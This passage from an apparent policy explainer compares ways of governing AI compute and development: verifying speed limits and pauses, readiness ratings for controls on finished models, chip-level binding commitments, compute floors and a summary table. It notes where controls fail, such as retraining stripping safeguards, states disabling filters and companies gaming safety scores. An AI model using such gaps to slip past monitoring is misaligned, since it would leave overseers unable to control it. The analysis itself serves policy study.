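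A law could bind every company at once, but a government would have to verify compliance. The New Indian Express opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's proposed speed limit with Cold War arms treaties. Governments could count missiles by satellite, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. Kimpson and colleagues found in simulations that power readings can reveal most training runs, so the article is too pessimistic in claiming that a data centre training a new model looks exactly like one answering questions. But power readings can't show whether the training is for safety research or how much sooner it will bring the next model. A ban on large training runs would therefore be much easier to verify than a speed limit.

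In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend preparing now for a possible slowdown, with policies that would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated. Preparing early seems sensible, because it takes time to put auditors and measuring tools in place, and a pause may have to start quickly.

Anthropic's delay doesn't affect the start-up. Under a 100% inference floor, a frontier company couldn't do the 512-chip run, but the start-up still could unless the law covered everyone. Any legal pause therefore needs its own threshold to determine who must stop.

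### Controls on the finished model

After 57 days, the start-up has a model, and further controls depend on how people use it. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for governing this stage: six that monitor use, seven that verify what a provider reports and seven that restrict what a model or user can do. Ansari rated the readiness of each using academic papers and documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

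| Readiness | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Providers already sell the underlying technology | 15 | Token counts, account identity, output filters, rate limits |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from a secure enclave of which model ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy use per request |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms count as ready, but a mechanism counts as ready if a major provider sells the technology behind it, even if a regulator couldn't rely on the result. For example, providers' reports on what their models can do count as ready, although nobody outside the providers can verify them. Ansari assigned most of the ratings alone. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step stricter on the other two. Using the stricter ratings would reduce the fifteen to thirteen.

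How well the mechanisms work depends on whom they have to stop. Ansari judged thirteen of the twenty adequate against a user with few resources, six against a better-equipped user and three against a user with a state's resources. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because the state can turn off the filters and falsify the records. Only rate limits, enclave proofs and cryptographic signatures on a model's actions offered partial protection.

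Someone who retrains a model can also remove the safeguards built into it. External filters and account suspensions still work, but only while the model runs on a platform that the person doesn't control.

The start-up would run its model on chips it rents, so most of these controls would depend on its honesty. If it sold the model through a large cloud company's AI platform, the platform could meter, filter and suspend users. If it published the model for anyone to download, nobody could impose those controls on every copy.

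### Which schemes fit together

Compute thresholds and safety buffers work well together because a threshold can select the models that need attention, while the buffers determine how much testing each one gets. Identity checks would also complement rules built into the chip, because the chip can count operations but cannot identify who ordered them.

Hardware could also make pauses more credible. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner locks its chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and can't unlock them early. If Anthropic had such chips, it could block them from large training runs until January, and outsiders could verify the commitment. That would largely answer the complaint that nobody can see the delay, provided Anthropic couldn't train on other chips.

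The token counts that providers already keep could help auditors check a 70% inference floor. They could multiply the tokens served to customers by the FLOP per token and compare the result with the chips the company says it uses for inference. The company would need to explain a large gap, which could come from inefficient software rather than a breach of the floor.

In other pairs, the two measures mostly overlap. Floors that leave 5% of compute for capability research limit it in much the same way as Calero's cap on research compute. If the floors leave a company 5,000 chips for research and the cap allows 8,000, the cap adds paperwork but no further limit. A 14-day wait is redundant if a 90-day or nine-month wait already applies. Chip sellers and cloud companies may also ask the same customers who owns them, when both could use one shared record. A steep price curve with a fixed cut-off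 adds nothing to an ordinary threshold unless people pay the price.

If the start-up's model were dangerous for reasons unrelated to size, no combination of size-based rules would do much about the danger. Someone would have to test the model or ask what it was for.

| Scheme | Trigger | Who decides | When it acts | Burden on small users | Evidence that it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
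| In-house tiers and cost curves | Model size, energy or distance from baseline | Employer | Before each request | Low, unless the request is unusual | Simulated energy savings; mixed results on attacks | Distance is a poor guide to harm |
| Providers' access tiers | Payment record or vetted purpose | AI company | Before and during use | Low for ordinary work | Cybersecurity filters worked as designed in tests | Dishonest applicants may pass |
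| Identity checks at clouds | Amount of rented compute | Cloud company and regulator | Before and during rental | None below the threshold | Precedent in banking | Customers can go elsewhere |
| Training thresholds in law | Training FLOP, sometimes revenue | Legislature or regulator | Mostly around release | None to moderate | In force, with no measured effect on safety | Miss small dangerous models |
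| Export licences | TPP rented to covered companies | BIS | Before shipment or a change of use | Low for most | Cancelled deals; modelled delays | Buyers can hide their customers |
| Progressive compute tax | Compute used | Government | When the developer buys or uses compute | Low with an exemption | Theory and other industries | Nobody knows the right rate |
| Rules in the chip | Cluster size, FLOP or expired licence | Whoever signs the rules | During the run | Low if the cluster counts as small | No complete device | Years away; can't judge purpose |
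| Compute floors | Share of a company's compute | Government and auditors | Continuously | None if limited to frontier companies | Modelling only | Allowance grows with total compute |
| Safety buffers | Compute, autonomy, reach and test results | Government coordinator | During internal use | Low | One invented example | Companies can game the scores |
| Pauses and delays | Company's choice or a law | Chief executive or government | Before training | None unless the law covers everyone | Two to three days gained from one company's delay, by forecast | Rivals continue; hard to check |
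| Controls on the finished model | Each request | AI company | Before, during and after the answer | Low | Technology for 15 of 20 in commercial use | Fail when users run the model themselves |
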